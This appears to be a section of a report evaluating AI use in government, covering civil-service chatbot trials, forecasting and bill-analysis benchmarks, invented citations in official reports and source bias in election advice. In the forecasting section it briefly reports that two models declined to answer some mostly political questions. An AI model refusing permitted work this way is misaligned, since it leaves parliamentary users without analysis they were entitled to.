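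### Redbox and its replacements

The British government started with a more modest tool, a chatbot for civil servants called Redbox. It was built by the Incubator for AI, a team of developers in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Users could choose among several language models, add documents and ask for help with a task, according to DSIT's official record. For example, an official preparing a minister for a meeting on steel tariffs could add five reports and ask for a two-page briefing.

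By summer 2025 Redbox had more than 6,000 users, who sent it 30,000 messages a week, according to *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, an analysis by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the social effects of algorithms. That is about five messages per user per week, though some people probably used Redbox heavily and many had probably tried it and stopped. By October the government was closing it down.

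Redbox was closed mainly because of Microsoft's competing product. Many departments had gained free access to Copilot Chat, and Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far* reports that the government had already bought Microsoft packages containing similar tools. DSIT also closed other pilots, including Parlex, which searched and analysed decades of parliamentary debates. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* reports that the government considered several of them "superseded by more modern, widely available platforms". The closure is poor evidence about whether Redbox gave good advice, because a government can close a useful tool when it is already paying for a similar one.

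The Department for Business and Trade kept its own version of Redbox, which it had adapted for its staff and now calls DBT Assist. Users choose a tool for a particular job instead of starting with an empty chat window. One tool, the Submissions Checker, reviews officials' written advice to ministers, and the department is working on another that would find precedents for trade negotiations. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) quotes a policy adviser who found the checker "impressive" at challenging unclear arguments and weak evidence, and who thought it saved time because fewer papers came back for correction. A single favourable comment in a blog post by the department's own staff is weak evidence, but the department could test the adviser's claim by counting how many papers come back.

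The Department for Business and Trade had planned to evaluate Redbox in a trial that ran until March 2025. Its *Understanding the evaluation's role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (2025) describes a first phase in which staff would complete surveys before and after getting access and keep a diary for a week. These methods can show what people use a chatbot for and whether it meets their expectations. They are less suited to showing whether a briefing was accurate, because users will not report errors they miss.

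### What the Copilot trials measured

The largest British trial gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 government employees from September to December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* lists a dozen participating organisations, including the tax authority, the Home Office and the Welsh Government. Participants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day (Werner, 2025, *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains*). That is about 6 per cent of a working day of seven hours and 24 minutes.

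To report a time saving, people have to guess how long the task would have taken without Copilot. Someone who reads a summary in five minutes may think the full report would have taken an hour, when they would have skimmed it in fifteen minutes or not opened it. The average reported saving also doesn't account for any errors in the summary.

The Department for Business and Trade took part in the wider trial and examined its own staff's use in more detail. It gave about 70 per cent of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. The department's report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), combines usage data, diaries, interviews and a small set of observed tasks. The department asked nearly all licence holders to keep a diary for a week, and 32 per cent did so. Among these respondents, 72 per cent were satisfied with Copilot, and volunteers were no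 more satisfied than people chosen at random. Volunteers' enthusiasm is therefore less likely to explain the result, although the two-thirds who returned no diary may have felt differently.

For each task, respondents recorded how long it took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. The evaluators corrected the results by counting all the time spent on a task as a loss if respondents had not used Copilot's output, or had done the task only because they had Copilot. Suppose an official estimated that an image would take two hours to make without Copilot, made one with it in 30 minutes and threw it away. The uncorrected figures would show a saving of 90 minutes, and the corrected ones a loss of 30 minutes.

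These corrections cut the average saving on data analysis from 2.0 hours per task to 0.6, and on brainstorming from 2.1 hours to 0.5. For generating images, a saving of 1.5 hours became a loss of half an hour. The saving on drafting documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3, which made it the largest after the corrections. The correction may be too harsh on extra tasks, since using Copilot to run a check that nobody had time for before may be valuable. Even the corrected savings depend on respondents' guesses about how long the work would have taken without Copilot.

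The department therefore also watched staff do four kinds of task, six people with Copilot and five without. The evaluation scored the results for accuracy and quality from 1 (poor) to 5 (perfect).

| Task | Average time with / without Copilot | Accuracy with / without | Quality with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 / 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 / 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |
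| Making slides | 10:47 / 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 / 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |

Copilot users made slides in less than two-thirds of the time it took without Copilot, but their accuracy was far worse, so measuring time alone would have made this look like a success. In data analysis they were slower and less accurate, even though diary respondents had reported saving time on it. Copilot users did best on summaries, which they finished in less than a third of the time and with higher scores. But there were only 11 participants, so one slow reader or skilled spreadsheet user could have shifted an average a long way. The department treats these results only as a supplement to the diaries.

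The tested version of Copilot also dates from late 2024. Current models are much more capable and would probably do better on the spreadsheet and the slides. The difference between reported and measured time savings may persist even with better models, because it comes partly from people's poor sense of how long work takes.

Policy and legal staff found Copilot less useful than colleagues in human resources or communications did. It helped them with simple tasks, but they felt their main work needed more knowledge of context and closer attention to wording. One interviewee said of bringing everything together, "Only a person can do that". The evaluators interviewed 13 Copilot users across many roles, so this finding rests on very few policy officials. Still, it suggests that a ministry's average savings may be a poor guide to the savings among people who write its policy advice.

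The evaluation also shows why saved time does not automatically produce more or better work. Some Copilot users said they spent it on strategic tasks, and others on training or a lunchtime walk. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement in users' productivity. The department found no robust evidence of higher productivity, but it had collected little data on this because measuring productivity was not a main aim.

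Respondents said they spent less time checking 51 per cent of the emails they wrote with Copilot than they would have otherwise, which may be sensible for routine emails. In 15 per cent of data analysis cases, they either did not check the output or could not say how the checking time compared. This is more worrying because accuracy was low in the observed spreadsheet tasks, and a wrong total could go straight into a minister's briefing.

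### Sorting the public's replies with Consult

The government has kept Consult, which analyses replies to public consultations. Neowin reports that the tool is expected to cut staffing costs by up to £20 million. Like the UAE's 70 per cent figure, this is a forecast, and it depends on how many consultations use the tool and how much checking officials still have to do.

A tool that sorts consultation replies is easier to evaluate than a general chatbot, because people can sort the same replies and compare the results. Suppose officials find that 240 replies to a housing consultation raise the problem of small landlords, and the tool selects 200 replies, of which 180 are correct. Its precision is 90 per cent (180 of 200) and its recall is 75 per cent (180 of 240). The officials can then read the 60 replies it missed. The summary may still be fair if these are a random selection, but if most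 come from people who write poor English, the tool has made that group less visible to the minister. Even if the tool sorted every reply correctly, the minister would still have to decide how much the small landlords' problem should count. The incubator's *Site Map* lists a published evaluation of Consult.

### American agencies

The General Services Administration, which manages buildings and purchasing for the US federal government, launched a chatbot for its staff in March 2025. In the first five weeks, 3,959 employees used it, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Learning about GSA employees' GenAI usage and support needs*. The evaluators, who work within the agency, combined usage logs with a survey and six interviews to find out how staff used the chatbot and what kept them from using it.

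The agency had earlier given about 250 employees access to Google's Gemini for 90 days. The evaluators interviewed ten of the 13 most frequent users and found that even they differed widely in what they knew about AI and expected of it. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence users needs* (2025) also reports that people differed in how much back and forth they would tolerate to get a good answer. Someone who gives up after the first reply may get much less from the same model than a colleague who asks follow-up questions. For later tools, the evaluators recommended checking whether benefits such as time savings are real and studying how staff use the output in their work.

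Both studies looked at general office use. Drafting or repealing a federal regulation would be a harder test for an AI adviser, because the agency has to give reasons for the change and a court can strike it down if those reasons are inadequate. Suppose an agency used a model to list 500 rules that the law no longer required. Lawyers could estimate the list's precision by checking a random sample of it, but to estimate recall they would also have to check some of the rules the model left out. The agency could not work out either measure from the number of pages it repealed.

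### What ministers ask chatbots

Ministers also use chatbots themselves, but much less is known about their use than about civil servants' use. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with AI chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot his unsorted ideas, asks it to organise them and add two or three more, thinks about the reply and then speaks to it again, usually for four or five rounds.

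AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom of information request for Wildberger's prompts, and the ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his capacity as minister. That reply and his reported chatbot use can both be true if the ministry regards these conversations as private. But a digital minister who spends an hour a day organising his thoughts probably spends some of it on digital policy. If an idea Claude suggested in the second round later appeared in a bill, the ministry's files might not show where it came from. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär. The chancellor's office had missed its deadline for a reply when AlgorithmWatch published its analysis.

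The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has described trying an AI tool on a legislative project, the "active pension", which gives people a tax break for working past retirement age. He found the results astonishing, "even down to specific wording", but did not name the tool. It is hard to judge how impressive the results were without knowing the tool and the prompt, because a tool with web access might have found wording that officials or commentators had already published.

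The best record of a minister using AI comes from Britain, where New Scientist obtained seven ChatGPT prompts from Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on, what digital inclusion means and why small and medium-sized businesses in the UK were so slow to adopt AI. The first two questions carry little risk. The third assumes that adoption is slow, and a chatbot may well explain why without checking whether it is. A civil servant might first have asked which businesses he meant and whom he was comparing them with.

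The government rejected later requests for broader sets of prompts as "vexatious", a ground for refusal in British freedom of information law. A broad request could take officials a long time to answer, and some prompts may contain confidential material. But the seven published prompts are too few to show how ministers usually use chatbots. The wording of a prompt can affect the advice. In AlgorithmWatch's small tests, naming a different politician as the audience sometimes reversed a model's assessment of the evidence.

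AlgorithmWatch warns that officials who ask chatbots similar questions may get similar answers and mistake them for a consensus. A minister would normally give more weight to a view shared by three advisers than to one person's opinion. If all three started from the same model's summary, their shared view may deserve little more weight than a single opinion.

### The tariff formula

AlgorithmWatch also discusses a much bigger suspected case. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced new tariffs on imports from most countries, and observers soon worked out the formula. It divided the US goods trade deficit with a country by US goods imports from that country and halved the result, with a minimum tariff of 10 per cent. If the US imported goods worth $10 billion from a country and exported $4 billion to it, the deficit would be $6 billion, or 60 per cent of imports, and the tariff would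 be 30 per cent.

People then found that several chatbots suggested this kind of formula when asked how to solve trade deficits. This is weak evidence that officials got it from one. The formula is simple arithmetic on two easily available numbers, so an official could have come up with it in minutes. Most people also tried the chatbots after the announcement, so their questions may have hinted at the answer, and any tool with web access could have found it in the news. AlgorithmWatch itself calls the example "admittedly unprovable". Drafts, messages or prompts from the officials who chose the formula would be much better evidence.

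The chatbots' answers also included warnings that the formula was very simplistic and carried many risks. If officials did take the formula from a chatbot, they ignored those warnings, and a more accurate model might not have prevented that.

### Faster work and better policy

None of these figures measures whether policy got better. The observed tasks at the Department for Business and Trade came closest, because they measured the accuracy and quality of what people produced. But for a good summary of a report to lead to a good policy, the official who reads it has to give sound advice, the minister has to act on it, and the policy has to work. Its effects can take years to appear, and a change in the economy may matter more than anything an adviser wrote.

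A ministry could still measure the earlier steps. It could randomly select half of its submissions to go through a tool like the Submissions Checker, then compare how many from each half ministers' offices sent back. If they sent back 30 of 100 unchecked submissions and 20 of 100 checked ones, a difference of this size would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the checker did nothing. With 400 submissions in each group and the same percentages, it would very rarely arise by chance.

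Fewer returned papers could also mean that the tool had made weak arguments sound more convincing. Experts who did not know which papers had gone through the checker would therefore need to rate a sample for factual errors, missing options and unsupported forecasts. The UAE could test its legislative system by comparing similar laws written with and without its help, measuring how long each law took and how often the cabinet had to correct it within two years. If laws written with the system took three months instead of ten but needed twice as many corrections, the time saved might not be worth it.

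## How accurate is AI analysis of bills and policy options?

AI models can reconstruct the official case for a routine bill fairly well, and the best of them forecast events about as accurately as a prediction market. Nobody has shown that they can forecast a policy's effects, which is often what a committee most wants to know. Several governments have published reports with invented references that their reviewers missed. Models improve quickly, so some of these results come from systems that few people would choose today.

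### Explaining bills and recommending policies

Romanian bills come with an official statement of the reasons for them. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (March 2026) tested how closely six language models could reproduce these statements for 15 bills. Each model was given a description of the changes a bill would make, without the statement, and asked to write the most likely statement in Romanian. The models did this five times per bill, producing 450 texts. A language model then compared each text with the official statement and scored it from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

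| Model | Overall closeness | Arguments covered | Agreement on facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.75 |

The OpenAI and Anthropic models did clearly better than Meta's three Llama models. But a score of 4.6 is less impressive than it sounds, because the judge never gave less than 3. Longer texts also tended to score higher, perhaps because they covered more of the arguments or because the judge was biased towards length. The top three models wrote roughly two to three times as much as the others.

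Claude Haiku 4.5 tied for first on overall closeness but did worse on facts. It tended to find the right kind of argument and then support it with a wrong date or an article number that does not exist. A busy assistant could easily miss such an error, because the rest of the text reads as if someone who knows the law wrote it. The models had only the description of the bill, so document retrieval would probably have prevented some of these mistakes.

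Bills that put EU directives into national law or changed procedures were easier, averaging 4.53 for closeness, while one that set aside money for a particular religious institution averaged 3.93. Statements for procedural bills and EU directives follow a template that appears many times in a model's training text, but the reasons for funding a particular institution may lie in an unwritten local political bargain.

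A perfect score would mean only that a model had matched the sponsor's stated reasons. A sponsor writes to win support, and may leave out the real motive or be wrong about the effects. If the sponsor of the rent cap said it would keep families in their homes without reducing construction, a model that predicted this would score 5. An answer that included the finding of most rent control studies, that construction fell, would score lower even though it would be more informative for the committee. The test is a better guide to narrower uses, such as helping an opposition member anticipate the arguments for a bill.

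All six models date from 2024 or 2025. Current models probably get more of the facts right, but nobody seems to have repeated the test with them.

Researchers have also compared models' policy recommendations with those of experts. In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025) removed the recommendations from ten papers on Chinese social security, gave the rest of each paper to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and asked for new recommendations. Experts then compared these with the originals. The models did well at designing systematic policies but were weaker at balancing different groups' interests and controlling the cost to the state. DeepSeek-R1 did better than GPT-4o on every dimension.

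Both models are now old, so the study is poor evidence that current ones have the same weaknesses. The models also had a large advantage, because researchers had already collected and analysed the evidence for them. Nobody carried out the recommendations, so the experts could judge only how sensible they looked.

### Forecasting events

Forecasts are easier to score, because events eventually show who was right. The usual measure for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose an adviser gives the rent cap an 80 per cent chance of passing:

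- If the council passes it, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If the council rejects it, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Lower is better, and researchers average the scores over many questions. Someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng) used this measure in FABENCH, an October 2026 test that includes recent models. It has 287 questions on subjects such as the economy, health and politics. One question is whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed 0.6 per cent. The models had to answer as if it were 1 July 2026, which was after their main training data ended. When given document retrieval, they could search an archive of news and web pages from before that date, which another model had screened for later information.

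Wang and colleagues convert the average Brier score into a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 50 per cent gives an index of 50, and perfect forecasts give 100.

| Model | Brier Index without retrieval | Brier Index with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 57.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 57.2 |
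| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.3 | 51.8 |

Retrieval improved every model, by 3.4 points on average. Leaked outcomes are unlikely to explain most of the gain, because the news archive alone, which contains nothing from after 1 July, produced about four-fifths of it. GPT-6 Astra's index of 58.4 is better than guessing. A forecaster would get the same score by giving the correct answer a probability of 58.4 per cent every time.

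How much retrieval improved a model's accuracy depended largely on how much the model read. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without retrieval, but it read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points. Kimi K3, one of the models that read the most, gained 5.8 points. Officials should therefore check what an AI adviser read, since a model with web access may do little research.

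For 54 of the questions, Wang and colleagues could compare the models with Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The price of a bet serves as the market's estimate of the event's probability. With retrieval, six of the eight models roughly matched the market, scoring between 1.8 points below it and 2.7 above. Without retrieval, all eight scored below it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined to answer some questions, mostly political ones, which would make them less useful as advisers to a parliament.

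A council also needs to know whether a forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated, so that, for example, events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. With retrieval, GPT-6 Astra's probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 5.8 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 11, although their Brier Indexes were less than one point apart. If the council would pay for emergency housing only when the risk of a shortage exceeded 30 per cent, an 11-point error could change its decision.

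On 76 questions, about a quarter of the total, the models' average score was worse than that of a constant 50 per cent forecast, with or without retrieval. Good forecasters also do worse than 50 per cent on some questions. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave the likelier outcome a 75 per cent chance on every question, that outcome would not happen on a quarter of them, and the forecaster would score worse than 50 per cent on each of those. This forecaster's Brier Index would be about 57, close to that of the leading models. The models' poor scores on a quarter of the questions could therefore reflect uncertain events as much as poor reasoning.

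The models' research records are better evidence of poor reasoning. In some cases, models trusted a specific but unofficial report, such as a launch date relayed on social media, over a newer official statement. In others, they applied a correct fact to the wrong case, for example by using one coin's production timetable to forecast another's. They also followed published forecasts that all overestimated a film's opening sales, a mistake a careful human might have made too. An adviser on the rent cap could make the first error by trusting a housing blog over the city's latest permit figures.

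### Forecasting the effects of a policy

A named source settles each FABENCH question within months. The effects of a rent cap on construction, however, might take five years to appear, and even then nobody could observe what would have happened without the cap.

Suppose builders start 1,000 flats in the year before the cap and 800 in the year after. An adviser who forecast fewer than 900 would have been right. But if higher interest rates alone would have cut the number to 750, the cap raised construction by 50 flats, whereas if builders would otherwise have started 1,100, it reduced construction by 300. Economists can estimate how many flats builders would have started without the cap by looking at similar cities that don't have one, but they may disagree about which cities are similar. The adviser's score would then depend on whose estimate the council used.

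This is a gap in the research as well as in FABENCH. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that predict outcomes in finance, health, energy and other fields. It includes only forecasts that can be scored against a later outcome, and excludes studies that estimate what caused past changes. Accurate forecasts of events may be a useful sign of good judgement, but they do not establish that a model can separate a policy's effect from everything else that happened.

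Acting on a forecast can also change the outcome. If an adviser predicts that the cap will reduce construction, the council may add a subsidy for builders, and construction may not fall. The forecast would then look wrong even if it was right about the original bill. Xu and colleagues list such feedback among the problems future research needs to solve.

A ministry could keep a record of an AI adviser's accuracy by asking it for two forecasts before each vote, one if the bill passes and one if it fails. Each forecast would specify a date and a source for checking it. For example, the adviser could forecast the number of building permits by the end of next year in each case. The ministry could score only the forecast for the outcome that occurred. After enough bills, it would know how far to trust the adviser's probabilities, but not whether the adviser had correctly predicted each bill's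 effect, which is the difference between the two forecasts.

A statistical model may be better than a language model at projecting a series of numbers, such as monthly rents. Xu and colleagues find no established advantage for language models in this task, and cite an experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it. A language model may be more useful for finding news that the numbers do not yet reflect, such as a builder's announcement that it will leave the city.

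### Invented references in official reports

An analysis also depends on its sources, and in 2025 and 2026 several governments published documents citing research that does not exist. Three of these cases are documented well enough to show how the errors got past review.

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review an IT system that automatically penalises jobseekers. In August 2025, people outside the department pointed out that Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July, contained non-existent references, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. A corrected version in October disclosed the use of GPT-4o, as the Australian Financial Review reported in *Deloitte AI report* (2025). The department had licensed and hosted the tool.

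Deloitte's checks failed to catch the errors, and the department accepted the report without finding them. In a letter of apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) admitted that its staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". In *Targeted Compliance Framework* (DEWR, 2025), the department complained to Deloitte that the errors had emerged only after the firm submitted the final version, and that it had expected the highest level of quality assurance. The department seems to have relied on the firm to check its own work. This is understandable when a client pays for an independent expert review, but it left nobody else to catch the errors.

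The Norwegian municipality of Tromsø had a similar problem with its own staff's work. In February 2025 it asked the public to comment on a plan to reorganise its schools and nurseries, supported by a report. The local newspaper iTromsø (2026) revealed that ChatGPT had invented some of the report's sources. The municipality withdrew the report, and its chief executive and head of education had to leave their posts.

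The municipality then hired the consultancy PwC to find out what had gone wrong. PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025) found that the project had no quality assurance system. Staff checked their own work, and managers reviewed the report too generally to notice the false sources. The municipality had not trained its staff to use AI. It required them to label AI-assisted work, but they had not labelled this report.

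PwC also concluded that the invented sources had not affected the proposal, because the council had already decided in 2021 that it wanted fewer and larger schools. This is only partly reassuring, because if the proposal would have been the same without the research chapter, then the chapter that residents read to understand the plan had little to do with the decision. Managers also had little reason to check references that did not affect the proposal.

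South Africa's draft AI policy passed through more official stages before the communications minister withdrew it in April 2026. The cabinet approved it in two steps, on 25 March and 1 April, and the government published it on 10 April, according to African News Agency's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources* (2026). About two weeks later, the news site News24 reported that the policy cited fictitious sources. At least six of its 67 references were fictitious.

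Officials explained the failure to a parliamentary committee on 26 May. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that two suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the draft without disclosing it. The department's director-general also said that the references came from a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish. She would not confirm that the false ones came from there, and the investigation was still under way. The department needed to compare the final text with earlier drafts if ChatGPT added the references during editing, and also to check its source material if they came from the Chilean document.

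The department had relied on staff to disclose their use of AI and to say which references they had not verified. The minister told the committee that the problem lay in the department's systems as well as its people. That same spring, the Home Affairs department suspended officials over a white paper on immigration that the cabinet had also approved. Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026) reports that some of the white paper's references matched no publication, while others had the wrong author, title, date or link.

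Invented references are hard to spot by reading. A US government report on children's health from May 2025 contained some with correct formatting, reputable journals and realistic identification numbers, according to PolitiFact. A reviewer has to look up every source, because checking only a few can miss all the false ones. Someone who looked up ten of the 67 references in the South African draft at random would have had about a 36 per cent chance of missing all six false ones. CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (2026) cites a count of 26 wrong footnotes out of 492 in a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency. Checking ten of those 492 at random would have missed every error more than half the time.

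Software can check every link in minutes, but finding a reference in a published paper no longer proves that the source exists. Nature (2026) reports that invented references have started to appear in the research literature.

These cases are poor evidence about how often current models invent references. Deloitte used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the accounts of the other two cases don't include which version of ChatGPT officials used. The cases are more useful as evidence about review, because a department that doesn't check references will publish any that its model invents, even if that happens rarely.

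### When some sources are easier to read

A model that cites only real sources can still give a distorted picture if it can read some sides of a debate more easily than others. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) examined this during Japan's February 2026 general election. They sent 36,300 requests from invented voters to GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast. Each voter asked which of 11 parties to support, and most gave an opinion on one of 12 issues.

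On many of these issues, a left-leaning opinion made all the models more likely to recommend the Japanese Communist Party. Opposing a change to the constitution, for instance, raised the share of answers that recommended the party by between 37 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 98 (the version of Grok that also searched the social network X). Yet on every issue where the Communists took a left-leaning position, at least one other party held the same position.

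Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to the sources available to the models. The Communist Party publishes its newspaper on a free website, while major Japanese newspapers block the programs that AI companies use to read websites. The party's website was among the most cited sources. Models also sometimes classified party websites as news media, though the researchers accept that the Communist newspaper is a borderline case because it looks and reads like any other paper.

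Their own results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. The two versions of Grok cited national newspapers more than any other type of source, yet showed the largest effect on the constitutional question. GPT-5 Mini relied most on party websites but showed a smaller effect. In March 2026 the researchers also tested newer models with and without web search. Left-leaning opinions raised GPT-5.4's recommendations of the Communists by 56 percentage points with search and 60 without it, and Claude Opus 4.6's by 43 and 42. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini showed a much weaker effect without search.

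The open website may still have influenced the answers through the models' training text. The form of the question probably mattered too, because the researchers asked for a single party. A model that rated the Communists only a slightly better match than their rivals could have named them almost every time. The same model might have given a much more balanced answer if asked for the three closest parties.

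Later models may do better, but source selection was still a problem in May 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news and found at least one factual error in nearly 36 per cent of their answers about elections. Hall discloses in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026) that he is a paid adviser to Forum AI, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

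An AI adviser on the rent cap could face the same imbalance. Landlords' associations and tenants' unions usually publish their reports free because they want people to read them, while many of the academic studies are behind a paywall. The committee's staff could test for this by asking the adviser the same question with the open web and then with a collection that includes the paywalled studies, repeating each version several times to allow for chance. If the advice consistently changed with the collection, the committee should find out which studies made the difference before it voted.

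## Who is better at finding and testing precedents, people or AI?

Neither people nor AI is clearly better at both finding and testing precedents. In an experiment with business students and GPT-4, the students missed most of the useful precedents but were fairly selective about the ones they used. GPT-4 used nearly everything it was given once the researchers hinted that a precedent might help. The researchers suggest that AI should propose precedents and people should screen them, but they did not test that arrangement. The best of the newer models they tried were about as selective as the students.

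### Why policymakers reason from earlier cases

Analogical reasoning means drawing a lesson for a new case from an earlier case that seems to work the same way. Policymakers rely on it when they have little direct evidence. For example, a government deciding whether to go to war cannot run a trial first.

In July 1965 President Lyndon Johnson had to decide whether to send many more American troops to Vietnam. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong argues in *Analogies at War* (1992) that memories of the Korean War shaped the decision. In Korea a communist North had invaded the South and American troops had driven it back, so intervention in Vietnam looked both necessary and likely to succeed. Khong also argues that China's entry into the Korean War, when American troops approached its border, helps explain why Johnson's advisers preferred gradual escalation to an all-out attack on North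 Vietnam.

George Ball, a senior State Department official, had disputed the comparison in an October 1964 memo. South Korea had a stable government and had faced an open invasion, whereas South Vietnam's governments kept falling and the insurgency had support within the South. Ball thought France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide, but Johnson sent the troops.

Johnson's advisers knew about both Korea and the French defeat in Indochina, but they disagreed about which one had the same causes as the Vietnam War. Finding possible precedents and testing whether their causes match those of the current case are separate tasks, and a person or a model may be good at only one of them.

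*Past Meets Present* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) cites research by historians which found that politicians tend to take the first comparison that comes to mind and rarely analyse it in depth. Some also choose a precedent to justify a decision they have already made. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) adapts an old joke about statistics, saying that politicians use history as a drunkard uses a lamppost, "for support rather than illumination". An AI adviser could make it easier to use history this way, since it can supply a precedent for almost any conclusion within seconds.

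### Surface and structural similarity

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of similarity between cases. Two cases have surface similarity if they involve many of the same people and things, and structural similarity if the causal connections within them form the same pattern. A precedent is useful if its causal pattern matches the new case more closely than the policymaker's current understanding does.

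*Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* (Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam, 2026) gives the business example of a drone maker that is thinking of keeping its drones and charging customers for each hour of flight. Rolls-Royce's practice of charging airlines for each hour a jet engine runs is a good precedent, because there too the manufacturer keeps the equipment and bears the cost when it breaks. Many managers would think of razors and blades instead, because both businesses involve a durable product and regular payments. That precedent fits less well, because a razor company profits from the blades, while the drone maker would have to pay for spare parts and repairs itself.

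### The experiment with students and GPT-4

Sen and colleagues tested whether people and language models can choose between precedents. They gave every participant the same two stories:

- A doctor wants to destroy a tumour without harming the healthy tissue around it. He aims several weak beams of radiation from different angles, so that they add up to a full dose only at the tumour.
- Shipwrecked sailors reported that dolphins had pushed them to safety. In fact dolphins push swimmers in all directions, and only the sailors whom they pushed towards land came back to tell the story.

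Each participant then got one of two problems. In the factory problem, a coastal factory needs a steady flow of supplies, but neither the roads nor the railway can carry them all. The radiation story suggests splitting the supplies between several routes. In the training problem, a company tries out a course on volunteers who may drop out at any time. Those who finish are 23 per cent more productive, but when the company makes the course compulsory, productivity falls by 8 per cent. The dolphin story explains why, since the company had results only for the volunteers who stayed. A ministry could make the same mistake with a voluntary pilot of a job-training scheme.

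The 199 participants were students at a French business school; 107 worked without a hint, and 92 received a hint that they could use one of the stories, without being told which. In *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, an earlier version of the study, Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025) also ran 60 trials with GPT-4, 15 with a hint and 15 without for each problem. The researchers asked everyone which story they had used and counted the answers.

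| Participants and story | Right story, used | Right story, missed | Wrong story, used | Wrong story, left out | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no hint, radiation | 3 | 45 | 4 | 55 | 43% | 6% |
| Students, no hint, dolphins | 13 | 46 | 0 | 48 | 100% | 22% |
| GPT-4, no hint, radiation | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 | None | 0% |
| GPT-4, no hint, dolphins | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 | None | 0% |
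| Students, hint, radiation | 12 | 34 | 6 | 40 | 67% | 26% |
| Students, hint, dolphins | 18 | 28 | 6 | 40 | 75% | 39% |
| GPT-4, hint, radiation | 15 | 0 | 14 | 1 | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-4, hint, dolphins | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 50% | 100% |

Among the students who had a hint and the dolphin story, 46 had the training problem, for which it was the right story. Eighteen of them used it, so recall was 18 ÷ 46, or 39 per cent. Six students with the factory problem also used it, wrongly, so precision was 18 ÷ 24, or 75 per cent. Without a hint, GPT-4 never reported using a story. Its precision in those rows would be 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, although Puranam and colleagues enter it as zero.

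Puranam and colleagues conclude that people have high precision and low recall, and that GPT-4 has the reverse. The counts support this for trials with a hint. Without a hint, the students used the radiation story wrongly four times and correctly three times, so their precision was low.

GPT-4's perfect recall is also weak evidence that it could tell which story fit, because with a hint it reported using both stories in 29 of its 30 trials. Always using both would give 100 per cent recall and 50 per cent precision, even without reading either story. The students did tell the stories apart, since with a hint 39 per cent used the dolphin story when it was right and 13 per cent used it when it was wrong. Sen and colleagues suspect that models treat the hint as an instruction to produce an analogy, whether or not one fits.

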